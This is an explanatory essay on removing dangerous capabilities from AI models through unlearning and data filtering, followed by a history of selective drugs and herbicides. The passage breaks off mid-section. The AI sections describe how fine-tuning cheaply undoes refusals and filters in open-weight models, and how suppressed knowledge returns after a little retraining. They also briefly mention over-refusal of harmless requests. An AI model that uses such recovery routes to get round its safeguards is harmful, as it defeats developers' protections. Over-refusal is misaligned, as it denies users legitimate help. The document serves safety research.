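# Removing dangerous capabilities from AI models while sparing related useful skills

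## What it means to remove one capability and spare another

Selective capability removal is the attempt to remove one ability from an AI model, usually a dangerous one such as expert help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while leaving its other abilities unchanged. This is hard because dangerous and useful abilities often rely on the same knowledge. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon draws on much of the same biology as a model that helps a vaccine laboratory. Developers already face this problem. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

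### How a model comes by its capabilities

A language model is a program that predicts text using a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is converted to numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them on. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the model's representation of that input. The last layer outputs a probability for each possible next token.

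Training begins with random weights and a very large collection of text. At each position the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that really followed and records the error, the loss. Over N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)

The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The software then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, produces a base model.

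During this stage, called pretraining, the weights come to encode grammar, arithmetic and pharmacology because all of them help predict the next token. Nobody chooses the abilities in advance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as producing capabilities more or less indiscriminately, with later training only drawing them out in a usable form. That later training, called fine-tuning, continues on a much smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample answers to imitate or rewards for the outputs that human raters prefer. Before release, the developer usually builds a system around the model, with a chat window, tools, and filters that block some inputs and outputs.

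A capability is a model's ability to perform a particular type of task, such as answering questions about drug doses or finding a bug in a program. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, observe that a fact is typically a localised piece of information, while a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, and so spreads more widely through the weights. Researchers measure capabilities with exam questions. Small models may do little better than guess on exams, so researchers measure their loss on text from the field instead. The higher the loss on medical articles, for example, the less medicine the model knows.

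### One body of knowledge, two uses

A researcher who designs a vaccine needs to know how a virus infects a cell and how the immune system responds. The same knowledge would help somebody who wanted to cause an outbreak. Such knowledge is usually called dual-use, and virology is the standard example. The details of software vulnerabilities are also dual-use, since the people who repair them work with those details every day. Barez and colleagues add that a model which no longer understands vulnerabilities may also fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations, so the removal could make it less safe in another respect.

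A developer has to choose how much related knowledge to remove along with a dangerous capability. Removing too little may leave enough to rebuild the capability, while removing more makes the model less useful to people such as vaccine researchers. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", gives the example of bomb-making. A developer could remove only the step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry behind them. This is a policy decision that technical skill can't settle, and developers could reasonably choose differently.

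### The running example: medicine out, biology kept

Much of the research on selectivity uses harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford, for instance, tried to produce models that lacked medical knowledge but retained knowledge of biology. They used medicine because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous capability. The example has since become common, and it is convenient for defining terms.

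The forget set is the data or questions that represent what the model should lose. Here it consists of articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. The retain set represents what the model should keep, and here it includes papers in physics, philosophy and biology. The biology papers are the close retain set, the part nearest in subject to the forget set. Rathi and Radford call them a "canary" because damage to neighbouring skills should show there first. Even in this easy example, the border between what to forget and what to retain is partly a matter of choice. The researchers counted exam questions on virology, anatomy and medical genetics as medicine, a classification that a biologist might well dispute.

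Medicine and biology are entangled, meaning they share data, weights or representations, so changing one changes the other. An article on cell biology may contain a paragraph on cancer treatment, and the model uses the same activations to represent "protein" in both subjects. Collateral damage is any performance the model loses on the retain set because of the intervention.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion weights and, in one version, left out the most medical fifth of the training text. In the largest model, this raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27. The loss rose about a third as much on biology questions, by 0.44, and by only 0.03 on general subjects. Some of the 0.44 may reflect the intended removal of medical knowledge, since biology exams contain some medicine and the figures do not separate the two. The choice of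 measure also matters, because loss can register a change too small to turn right answers into wrong ones. Rathi and Radford, who filtered their data differently, saw no noticeable decline in their largest models on multiple-choice questions about retained subjects, including biology.

Both forget-set and retain-set scores are necessary. Replacing a model's weights with random numbers would remove its medical knowledge, which would look like success on the forget set alone, but it would also destroy the skills meant to be spared.

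### Refusal, suppression, removal and restricted access

People who say that a model "can't" help with something may mean any of four different things.

A developer can make a model refuse questions about a forbidden subject by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals or by placing a filter in front of it. A filter leaves the weights unchanged. Refusal training changes them, but the loss in that training depends only on what the model writes. A small adjustment that makes the model refuse certain questions is enough to minimize that loss, so the gradient doesn't push the weights toward removing the underlying knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes variants of one underlying model that complied with or refused the same hazardous biology requests depending on which safeguards OpenAI had switched on.

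Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but normally keeps it out of the model's answers, even when the model tries to answer. Many methods called "unlearning" (changing a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour) turn out to do this. Some lower the probability of particular outputs. Others scramble the activations that the forbidden subject produces at some layer, which disrupts the path from the stored knowledge to the answer but can leave the knowledge largely intact. Barez and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and simple weight adjustments typically mask capabilities in this way.

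The running example shows how misleading suppression can be. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, a well-known unlearning method of the scrambling kind, to their filtered model. Loss on medical answers rose to 4.69 above that of an ordinary model, the highest of the methods they compared. They then fine-tuned on PubMed text and counted the tokens needed to bring loss on medical articles back to an ordinary model's level. The model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, and the model with both filtering and RMU needed about 150,000. Before fine-tuning, RMU had looked several times stronger than filtering, but adding it increased the number of tokens needed for recovery by only about half. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes from a wider set of studies that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

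Removal, in the strict sense, means that the knowledge is no longer in the model and has to be learned again. The cleanest standard for it comes from research on privacy, where the task is to delete somebody's records. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for procedures whose output nobody could tell from a model that had trained on D without F from the start. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions of models:

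Dist(unlearned models, models retrained without F) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of distance and τ a small tolerance; exact unlearning is the case where the two distributions are identical. One consequence is that a score of zero on the forget set proves little. A model that had never read the medical articles would still get some medical questions partly right from general knowledge, while a model that refuses everything gets none, and the second is further from the standard even though many benchmarks would rank it higher.

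This definition is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities because nobody can list the exact documents responsible for them. Safety researchers must rely on indirect evidence, above all how much retraining it takes to restore the capability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, ranks the possible outcomes from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, the model does not reveal the knowledge under ordinary questioning. In the strongest, which the survey describes as an open challenge, the knowledge stays gone even when an attacker has the weights. A model can still learn the knowledge from new data after it has been removed.

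Restricted access deliberately leaves the capability in the model and limits who can use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery in April 2026. OpenAI offered it only to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse and limit use to approved staff. At first these were enterprise customers in the United States, but since September eligible organisations anywhere can apply. This approach works only while the developer controls the weights, so it is not an option for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that fine-tuning can often undo such models' refusals and filters cheaply. Selective removal therefore matters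 most for open-weight models, because the other protections are either unavailable or weak.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Most developers treat the control of dangerous abilities as part of alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, February 2026) argues that it should be a separate goal, mainly because alignment depends on context. A good assistant answers a question differently for a teacher and for a vandal, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. The paper defines capability control as setting limits that hold in every context, even against users who are actively trying to get round them. Its example is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which no framing should unlock. A developer can impose such limits on the training data, on the weights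 and representations, or on the system around the model. The paper recommends using all three together because each fails in a different way.

Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control accounts for most of the performance that models lose in alignment training. They point to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, as a symptom. The conjecture is plausible, but they do not test it, and they acknowledge that current training mixes capability control and alignment too thoroughly to separate their effects on performance.

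The paper answers two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate control. The paper replies that context-sensitive judgement will always leave openings and needs a hard backstop. The second is that knowledge in large models is too diffuse to remove without harming general reasoning. The paper grants that perfect removal is difficult, but argues that increasing the resources needed to recover a capability already stops most attackers, whose resources are limited. That seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because the "absolute" limits in the definition then depend in practice on what resources an attacker has. The paper also concedes that dual-use knowledge makes such limits hard to define at all. The argument for a separate goal is persuasive as a way of making developers state which capabilities must go, but it does not establish that they can remove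 those capabilities without damaging others.

An older and more ambitious proposal in AI safety, from about 2023, held that a model in a high-stakes setting should know little beyond what its job requires. Developers would achieve this through "deep" forgetting, which changes the model's internal mechanisms as well as its outward behaviour. They could list what to keep and let everything else fade, or list what to delete. Limiting the model's abilities would also guard against failures that nobody has foreseen. Critics replied that a model ignorant of harmful things could not recognise them and would be easy to manipulate. Rathi and Radford's medicine example offers some evidence against that worry, at least for refusals, because models trained on data with medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

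### Why unlearning cannot be the whole answer

Barez and colleagues made the most thorough case for caution in January 2025. They accept that unlearning suits privacy, where the target is a set of identifiable records, but doubt that it can control capabilities. Their main argument is that removing knowledge may not remove a capability. If the capability comes from combining many harmless pieces of knowledge, a model that has lost the dangerous piece may rebuild it from those that remain, much as a competent programmer could work out an attack from basic programming concepts. To prevent this, a developer would also have to remove the harmless pieces, which the useful work depends on.

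Whether a detail about a software flaw is dangerous depends on who is asking and why, but a change to a model's weights applies to every user. Barez and colleagues think such knowledge needs some form of access control. They also stress how little a developer can verify, because a test can show that the model failed to produce certain content in certain ways but can't rule out that another method would work.

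The paper reviews other people's experiments and reports none of its own. Its example of a model rebuilding a deleted chemical synthesis from its remaining knowledge illustrates what may happen. Experiments are needed to show how often models do this and how that changes as they get better at reasoning. The reconstruction argument is also stronger against deleting a few facts than against deleting a whole field, because deleting a field leaves the model fewer pieces to combine. But a developer whose customers include vaccine researchers would rather not delete a whole field. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be one component of a safety framework, and the later results on medicine and biology don't contradict that.

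It is still unclear whether a harmful skill differs from related useful skills in the data, the weights or the representations in a way that a developer can act on with acceptable trade-offs. It is also unclear what the developer should do if there is no such difference. Chemists have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, because a drug or a weedkiller has to harm one organism and spare another that shares most of its biochemistry.

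## How drugs and herbicides were made selective

The German physician Paul Ehrlich observed that some dyes stain particular organs or microbes and leave others unstained. He reasoned that a chemical might also attach to a parasite and poison it without harming the patient, and he called this imagined drug a magic bullet. *Drugs That Changed Society*, a history of the early antibiotics, describes the idea as "wrong but fruitful".

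The search was mostly trial and error. *The Discovery of Penicillin* quotes Ehrlich's procedure, which was to take a substance with some known activity, make derivatives of it and test each one. His laboratory had already set aside compound 606, which contains arsenic, when a second round of tests showed that it worked against syphilis in rabbits. Doctors tried it on more than 20,000 patients before commercial production began, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, and it came into general use in 1910 as Salvarsan. For the next twenty years, Salvarsan and a close derivative were the only drugs of this kind against bacterial infections. Ehrlich could not predict which compounds would be selective before testing them, because nobody yet knew which differences between a microbe and a patient a chemical might exploit.

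### Measuring selectivity

The therapeutic index of a drug compares the dose that harms with the dose that helps:

therapeutic index = highest dose the patient tolerates / lowest dose that cures

Because patients vary, pharmacologists now often use the dose that harms half of a group and the dose that helps half. Laboratories apply the same ratio to cells in a dish, usually under the name selectivity index:

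selectivity index = concentration that harms the cells to be spared / concentration that stops the target organism from growing

Atoxyl, an arsenic drug that doctors gave for sleeping sickness in the early 1900s, had an index near 1. *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940* reports that the dose needed to clear the parasites was almost the same as the most that patients could survive, and that up to 20% of patients lost some or all of their sight. Doctors kept using it for years because it was cheap, easy to inject and stable in tropical heat.

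The index depends on which two organisms are compared, as well as on the chemical. Penicillin has a very high index for a streptococcus and a human, but it has practically no selectivity between a streptococcus and a harmless bacterium that is equally sensitive to it.

### Albert's three principles

By the 1940s there were more successes to learn from, and in 1948 and 1949 the Australian chemist Adrien Albert lectured at University College London on what they had in common. The lectures grew into *Selective Toxicity*, whose first edition came out in 1951. Albert later recalled that it was very small because so little was known about what made a chemical selective. The book covered substances that "affect certain cells without harming others, even when they are close neighbours". The effect need not be fatal or lasting, so general anaesthetics count as well as weedkillers and insecticides.

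Later editions of *Selective Toxicity* group the possible differences under three principles. Comparative distribution is about where a chemical goes. Albert (1973) pointed out in *Differences in distribution* that a substance that poisons both organisms can still be selective if only the unwanted one accumulates it. Comparative biochemistry covers the molecules and reactions each organism depends on, and comparative cytology covers how its cells are built, including whether they have a wall.

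The University of Lucknow's lecture notes *Selective toxicity* (2020) use a simpler division. Some differences between organisms, in uptake and breakdown, affect how much of a chemical reaches its target. An insect, for instance, has more surface for its weight than a mammal, so a contact poison can give it a larger dose. Other differences are in the target itself, which one organism may have and the other lack. A designer can therefore work on exposure or on the target, and the most successful products have used both.

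### Targets that the spared organism lacks

Penicillin acts on the bacterial cell wall. In most bacteria, the wall contains a mesh of peptidoglycan, which consists of long sugar chains linked by short peptides. The mesh keeps the cell from bursting under its high internal pressure. An enzyme links two chains by binding the two D-alanine amino acids at the end of a peptide, cutting off the last one, and joining the rest of the peptide to the neighbouring chain.

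Part of the penicillin molecule has nearly the same shape as those two units, so the enzyme binds penicillin as well. The reaction opens a strained ring in the drug and leaves the enzyme attached to it by a bond that breaks very slowly. Other enzymes keep cutting the old mesh to make room for growth, but no new ties form, so the wall weakens until the cell bursts. Human cells have no peptidoglycan and no enzyme for tying it, so doctors can give penicillin in very large doses.

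Lacking a drug's target protects patients only from harm that would come through that target. Some people are allergic to penicillin, even though human cells have no cell wall, because their immune systems react to the drug itself.

Sulfonamides, which came into use in the 1930s, exploit a difference in how humans and bacteria get folate, a vitamin all cells need to make the building blocks of DNA. Humans get folate from food, while most bacteria make their own, partly from a small molecule called para-aminobenzoic acid (PABA). A sulfonamide resembles PABA closely enough to occupy the enzyme that normally uses it, which stops folate production. In 1940 the British biochemist Donald Woods found that extra PABA cancelled the drug's effect on bacteria, as expected if the two molecules compete for the same place on the enzyme.

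Sulfonamides are selective because humans lack this enzyme and get folate from food, whereas most disease-causing bacteria can't absorb folate and depend entirely on the pathway that the drugs block. A bacterium that could absorb folate from the patient's blood would survive the treatment.

### Shared targets with different shapes

Another enzyme, dihydrofolate reductase, has to process folate before cells can use it. Humans and bacteria each have a version of this enzyme that they can't do without, so blocking it would seem a poor way to treat an infection. Methotrexate, which strongly blocks both versions, is used to treat cancer and autoimmune disease, and its effects on healthy dividing cells limit the dose.

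Trimethoprim, an antibiotic developed by the American chemist George Hitchings and colleagues, blocks the same enzyme and is safe enough for routine bladder infections. The bacterial and human enzymes carry out the same reaction, but evolution has changed many of the amino acids around the pocket where the drug binds. A few billionths of a mole per litre halve the activity of the enzyme from *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, while the human enzyme requires a concentration tens of thousands of times higher. Doctors can therefore choose a dose that shuts down the bacterial enzyme and barely affects the human one. However, high doses can still disrupt folate metabolism in patients who already have too little folate.

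Doctors often combine trimethoprim with a sulfonamide to block a bacterial pathway at two steps. Humans lack the enzyme that the sulfonamide blocks, and trimethoprim binds poorly to the human version of the other enzyme.

Herbicide chemists found a similar difference among plants. The enzyme acetyl-CoA carboxylase (ACCase) starts the production of fatty acids, which plants need for their membranes. In most plants, the ACCase in the chloroplast, where fatty acids are made, is assembled from several proteins, but in grasses it is a single large protein. Two families of herbicides, called "fops" and "dims", bind the large protein and block it but hardly affect the assembled form. A farmer can therefore spray a soybean field to kill the grasses without killing the soybeans.

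This works because the weeds happen to have the sensitive enzyme and the crop has the other one. In a wheat field, the crop has the sensitive enzyme too, because wheat is a grass.

### Shared targets and different rates of breakdown

Wheat farmers nonetheless use several ACCase herbicides against wild oats. Wheat survives because the two plants modify the chemicals differently after absorbing them. With diclofop, one of the older "fops", wheat adds an oxygen-containing group to the molecule's ring structure and then attaches a sugar there, and the resulting product no longer blocks the enzyme. Wild oats mostly attach the sugar at a different point, where the bond breaks easily and releases the active herbicide.

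The herbicide propanil, used in rice, is the classic case. It stops photosynthesis by blocking the flow of electrons in the chloroplast, both in rice and in barnyardgrass, the weed that rice growers most want to kill. Rice leaves contain a large amount of an enzyme, aryl acylamidase, that splits propanil into two pieces that don't block photosynthesis. Barnyardgrass has very little of this enzyme. Photosynthesis falls in both plants shortly after spraying, but the rice recovers as it clears the chemical, while the weed dies. Some insecticides disable the enzyme, and rice that receives them together with propanil suffers damage, which is good evidence that the enzyme protects the crop.

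This kind of protection depends on the crop breaking down the herbicide quickly enough as it arrives, so the safety margin varies. Too high a dose can overwhelm the crop's enzymes, and cold weather can slow them down.

Manufacturers make some herbicides more selective by adding a safener, a second chemical that makes the crop break the herbicide down faster. Safeners usually work by causing the crop's cells to produce more of the enzymes that oxidise foreign substances or attach them to the small molecule glutathione. For example, manufacturers sell clodinafop, an ACCase herbicide for wheat, with the safener cloquintocet-mexyl, which speeds up breakdown in wheat far more than in the grass weeds. Researchers do not fully understand why the weeds respond less, and chemists discovered most safeners by screening compounds.

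Placement can sometimes make a treatment selective when chemistry can't. Sorghum growers plant seed coated with a safener, an antidote to the herbicide metolachlor, before they apply the herbicide. The safener might protect the weeds too, but they never receive any. This applies Albert's principle of distribution to the antidote instead of the poison.

### A difference built into the crop

Glyphosate blocks an enzyme called EPSP synthase, which plants need to make three amino acids. Animals don't have the enzyme because they get those amino acids from food, as humans do with folate. But glyphosate has almost no natural selectivity among plants, so for its first two decades on the market, farmers used it mainly to clear ground before sowing or to kill weeds where the spray would not touch a crop.

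Monsanto, the company that sold glyphosate, changed the crop instead of looking for a related chemical that some crop already tolerated. This was difficult because glyphosate sits in the same pocket of the enzyme as one of the enzyme's normal raw materials. Many altered enzymes that no longer bound glyphosate also bound the raw material badly, so the plant would have survived the spray but grown poorly. Monsanto found a solution in a soil bacterium, the CP4 strain of *Agrobacterium*, whose version of the enzyme has a slightly different pocket that binds the raw material well and glyphosate badly. The company put the gene for this enzyme into soybeans, which American farmers began planting commercially in 1996.

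A resistant soybean keeps making amino acids after being sprayed with glyphosate, while the weeds around it die for lack of them. Selectivity no longer depends on how distantly the crop and the weed are related. Glyphosate can kill weed beets in a field of resistant sugar beet, although both are the same species, at least until the weeds become resistant too.

The method works only if someone can alter whatever is to be spared. A seed company can alter its soybeans, but not the hedge at the edge of the field or a neighbour's tomatoes, which drifting spray kills as readily as it kills weeds.

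### Lolamicin and the bacteria of the gut

An antibiotic that spares harmless gut bacteria has to rely on a natural difference between them and harmful bacteria, because a doctor can't re-engineer a patient's gut bacteria before prescribing it. The two groups are much more similar to each other than either is to a human. In 2024, Kristen Muñoz, Paul Hergenrother and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *Nature* on lolamicin, an experimental antibiotic that uses such a difference unusually well.

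Lolamicin targets the Lol system, a set of proteins found only in gram-negative bacteria. These bacteria have two membranes, and Bertagnolli (2024), in *Antibiotic Compound Kills Hard-to-Treat, Infectious Bacteria While Sparing Healthy Bacteria*, explains that they use the Lol system to move lipoproteins, proteins with a fatty anchor, from the inner membrane to the outer one. Gram-positive bacteria have no outer membrane and no Lol system, so lolamicin doesn't harm them. Many gut bacteria are gram-negative and do have the system, but lolamicin spares them because their Lol proteins differ in sequence and shape from those of the harmful species.

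The difference in shape evolved long ago. In *E. coli* and its relatives, the pump that removes lipoproteins from the inner membrane contains two distinct proteins, LolC and LolE. Most other gram-negative bacteria seem to have an older version with two copies of a single protein, which *Outer membrane lipoproteins* describes as by far the most widespread.

Muñoz and colleagues started with compounds that AstraZeneca had already worked on, which blocked the system but barely affected ordinary bacteria. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team improved them. The compounds worked well on a laboratory strain with a leaky outer membrane, which suggested that too little of the drug was getting into ordinary bacteria. The team added an amine, a nitrogen-containing group that often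 helps drugs accumulate in such bacteria. More of the compound got in, but it no longer bound the target properly. They then merged the structures of two of the original inhibitors. They also realised that their accumulation test had misled them. The drug binds in the thin space between the membranes, which makes up less than a tenth of the cell's volume, so a compound could work there without showing up in a measurement of the whole cell. The team went back to the compounds they had discarded because of that test and found lolamicin among them.

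In the laboratory, lolamicin stopped the growth of *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 1 microgram per millilitre, and of *Enterobacter cloacae* at 4. It had no detectable effect on gram-positive bacteria. The university's own accounts differ on how well higher doses worked against drug-resistant strains from patients. Yates (2024), in *Study shows that lolamicin also wards off dangerous secondary infections*, reports that they killed up to 90% of the strains, while Yates (2025), in *Flightpath Biosciences licenses microbiome-sparing antibiotic developed at Illinois*, reports up to 100%. Gartrell and colleagues report that 8 micrograms per millilitre was enough for all the strains.

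The researchers also gave lolamicin by mouth to infected mice. All the mice with blood infections survived, as did 70% of those with pneumonia. To test the drug's effect on gut bacteria, they treated healthy mice for three days with amoxicillin, clindamycin, lolamicin or a placebo, and tracked the bacteria for another 28 days. Amoxicillin and clindamycin, both standard antibiotics, caused large changes in the bacterial community, while lolamicin caused no drastic ones.

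An experiment with *Clostridioides difficile* tested whether the difference affected the mice's health. This bacterium causes severe diarrhoea and tends to take hold after antibiotics have killed its competitors. Mice given amoxicillin or clindamycin were vulnerable to it, while those given lolamicin were largely protected. This is stronger evidence of a working gut community than a list of species would be, because the list can look normal even when the community no longer functions properly.

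Lolamicin acts on any bacteria whose Lol proteins fit it, harmful or not, so it would presumably kill a harmless strain of *E. coli* along with a dangerous one. Abaucin, another experimental Lol inhibitor, shows how closely the effect depends on the target. It stops *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a hospital pathogen with the older pump, at 2 micrograms per millilitre but has no effect on *E. coli* even at 128. Lolamicin works on *E. coli* but not on *A. baumannii*.

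It is less certain that people would benefit as the mice did. Muñoz argues that mice and humans have very similar gut communities, and that antibiotics disturb both in similar ways. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Lipoprotein transport system Lol may be a selective target for Gram-negative bacteria*, regard differences between species as the biggest obstacle. Only human trials can settle this, and Flightpath Biosciences, which licensed the drug family in 2025, hoped to begin them perhaps as early as 2026, after more safety studies. Kim Lewis, a microbiologist quoted in The Scientist's *An Antibiotic That Distinguishes Friend from Foe*, expected such a compound to take at least eight years to reach the clinic.

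### Amphotericin without the kidney damage

Amphotericin B has treated severe fungal infections since the late 1950s, but it can damage the kidneys. *Limitations of current chemotherapy and future of nanoformulation-based AmB delivery* cites a study of 707 patients in which 30% developed acute kidney failure. Since the 1990s, packaging the drug in tiny fat droplets, which changes where it goes in the body, has reduced the damage but not eliminated it.

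Amphotericin B binds ergosterol, a molecule in fungal membranes, and also the closely related cholesterol in human membranes. *Unpacking amphotericin B toxicity* reviews more recent work indicating that the drug kills cells mainly by forming clumps outside the membrane that draw ergosterol out of it. The drug also forms pores in the membrane, which researchers thought for decades were what killed the cells, but these appear to play a secondary part.

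Maji, Soutar and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning sterol extraction kinetics yields a renal-sparing polyene antifungal*, asked whether the sponge also explained the kidney damage. A variant that binds cholesterol but can't form pores still poisoned human kidney cells, and filling the sponge with cholesterol beforehand reduced the harm. They therefore sought a drug that extracts ergosterol but leaves cholesterol in place.

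Amphotericin already binds ergosterol somewhat more strongly than cholesterol. The team worked out the structure of the loaded sponge and found that one of the drug's hydroxyl groups, an oxygen with a hydrogen attached, probably helps to hold both sterols. They reversed the orientation of that group, which weakened the drug's binding to both sterols enough to eliminate the weaker binding to cholesterol.

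The new compound did no detectable harm to human kidney cells at 50 micromolar, the highest concentration tested. It stopped the yeast *Candida krusei* at 1 micromolar, so

selectivity index > 50 / 1 = 50

Even 32 micromolar was not effective against one strain of the mould *Aspergillus fumigatus*. No index can be calculated for that strain, because the experiments established neither the harmful concentration nor the effective one. In mice, ordinary amphotericin damaged the kidneys at 2 milligrams per kilogram, while the new compound caused little or no damage at 45 or more.

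Maji and colleagues suspected that the compound now extracted ergosterol too slowly, giving some fungi time to replace it. When they added ketoconazole, a drug that blocks ergosterol production, the lost potency returned. Tighter binding might have made the compound attach to cholesterol again, so they looked for a way to speed up extraction instead. A change at another position on the molecule did this without strengthening the binding. They combined this change with the earlier one in a compound called AM-2-19.

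| Compound | Binds cholesterol | Hours to extract half the ergosterol | Toxic to human cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphotericin B | Yes | 0.92 | Yes |
| With the faster extraction only | Yes | 0.42 | Yes |
| With the reversed group only | No | 2.75 | No |
| AM-2-19, with both changes | No | 1.23 | No |

AM-2-19 was potent against hundreds of fungal strains, including *Aspergillus* strains that had withstood the slower compound, and it spared the kidneys of mice.

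The drug has since reached patients under the names EL219 and turletricin. In October 2025 investigators presented three early safety studies in people, and Clinical Trials Arena reported that the drug caused no clinically meaningful kidney toxicity, even in adults with moderately impaired kidneys. The studies did not test whether it cures infections. A trial in 60 patients with invasive mould infections began in February 2026, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Phase 2 EL219 Versus Liposomal Amphotericin B or Voriconazole*. It compares EL219 with voriconazole, another antifungal, or with the fat-droplet form of amphotericin, which is a more demanding comparison than the original form would be.

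## How selective drugs and pesticides failed

Some drugs and pesticides designed to be selective harmed organisms they were meant to spare, and others gradually stopped working on their targets. In some cases the designers had overlooked a similarity between the target and the organism to be spared, relied on tests in an animal that could not show the harm, or protected one non-target organism but forgotten another. In other cases the product was selective when it went on sale, but weeds later became resistant or the chemical spread beyond where it was applied.

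### Bacterial ribosomes and human mitochondria

Aminoglycosides are a family of antibiotics that includes streptomycin, discovered in the 1940s, and gentamicin, which British hospitals still give to newborns with suspected infections. They bind to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and cause them to misread those instructions. Most human ribosomes differ enough from bacterial ones to be unaffected. But human cells also contain mitochondria, which supply most of their energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria and have kept their own ribosomes, where the drug's binding site is more like the bacterial version.

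Doctors learned early that these drugs could permanently damage hearing by killing the sensory hair cells of the inner ear. Up to 17% of patients who receive them intravenously have some damage to hearing or balance, according to the British prescribing guideline *MT‐RNR1 genotype testing for preventing aminoglycoside‐mediated ototoxicity* (McDermott, Hilton and colleagues, 2026). The link to mitochondria came from families in which ordinary treatment caused deafness. Prezant and colleagues sequenced mitochondrial genes from three such families and a fourth with inherited deafness in *Mitochondrial ribosomal-RNA mutation associated with both antibiotic-induced and non-syndromic deafness* (1993). All four had the same single-letter change, at position 1555 of a gene for ribosomal RNA. The change makes the human binding site more closely resemble the bacterial one.

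Matt, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Dissociation of antibacterial activity and aminoglycoside ototoxicity in the 4-monosubstituted 2-deoxystreptamine apramycin*, measured how much difference this makes. They replaced a short stretch of bacterial ribosomal RNA with the human mitochondrial version, with or without the mutation, and measured the concentration of each drug needed to halve protein production. Dividing the human figure by the bacterial one gives a selectivity index for the ribosome alone.

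| Drug | Bacterial ribosome (micromolar) | Mitochondrial type (micromolar) | Mitochondrial type with the mutation (micromolar) | Index without mutation | Index with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin | 0.02 | 11.1 | 0.69 | about 560 | about 35 |
| Neomycin | 0.02 | 2.64 | 0.35 | about 130 | about 18 |
| Apramycin | 0.08 | 115.6 | 47.5 | about 1,400 | about 590 |

The mutation reduces gentamicin's margin about sixteenfold. Even so, a margin of several hundred seems safe, and people without the mutation also lose hearing, so the ribosome probably doesn't fully explain the hearing loss. Hair cells also take up aminoglycosides readily and clear them slowly, which exposes their mitochondria to more of the drug than those in most other cells.

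Apramycin, a veterinary antibiotic, suggests that a redesign could work. In guinea pigs, gentamicin had almost no effect on hearing at 120 milligrams per kilogram and caused complete deafness at 160, while animals on apramycin kept some hearing at 430. Matt and colleagues attribute the difference to apramycin's weaker effect on mitochondrial ribosomes. But they compared uptake only in a kidney cell line, so less apramycin may be getting into hair cells. The drug has since entered early human trials, according to *Synthetic Biology and Systems Metabolic Engineering of Aminoglycoside Antibiotics*, a 2026 review.

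About 1 person in 330 carries one of three known risk mutations, and the British guideline estimates that 63–100% of people with the 1555 mutation lose hearing if they receive an aminoglycoside. For now, the main protection is the guideline's advice to test patients first where time allows and choose another antibiotic for carriers. But doctors can foresee only about a fifth of aminoglycoside use, and England's standard laboratory test can take six weeks, while a baby with suspected sepsis needs antibiotics within an hour.

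A faster test partly solves this. McDermott, Mahaveer and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Point-of-Care Genotyping to Avoid Aminoglycoside-Induced Ototoxicity in Neonatal Intensive Care*, tried a 26-minute cheek-swab test on 751 newborns. It found three carriers, who all received a different antibiotic, and the average wait for treatment stayed at about 55 minutes. About 17% of the tests gave no result, but a revised version later cut this to under 6%. Under the guideline, doctors should give the aminoglycoside if the infection is dangerous and no result is available. That is surely right, but it means some carriers will still lose their hearing, and the test does not protect patients without the mutations.

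### Fialuridine and the animals that tolerated it

Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA and interferes with the enzyme that the hepatitis B virus uses to copy its genes. In trials lasting up to four weeks, it strongly suppressed the virus, but the virus usually came back. In spring 1993, the US National Institutes of Health therefore began a trial meant to treat 15 patients for 24 weeks.

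For the first eight weeks the side effects were mild and the amount of virus in the blood fell steeply. In the thirteenth week one patient's liver failed, and the investigators halted the trial the next day. The damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995), in *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (FIAU)*, report that seven patients had severe liver toxicity, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants. Three others had milder liver damage.

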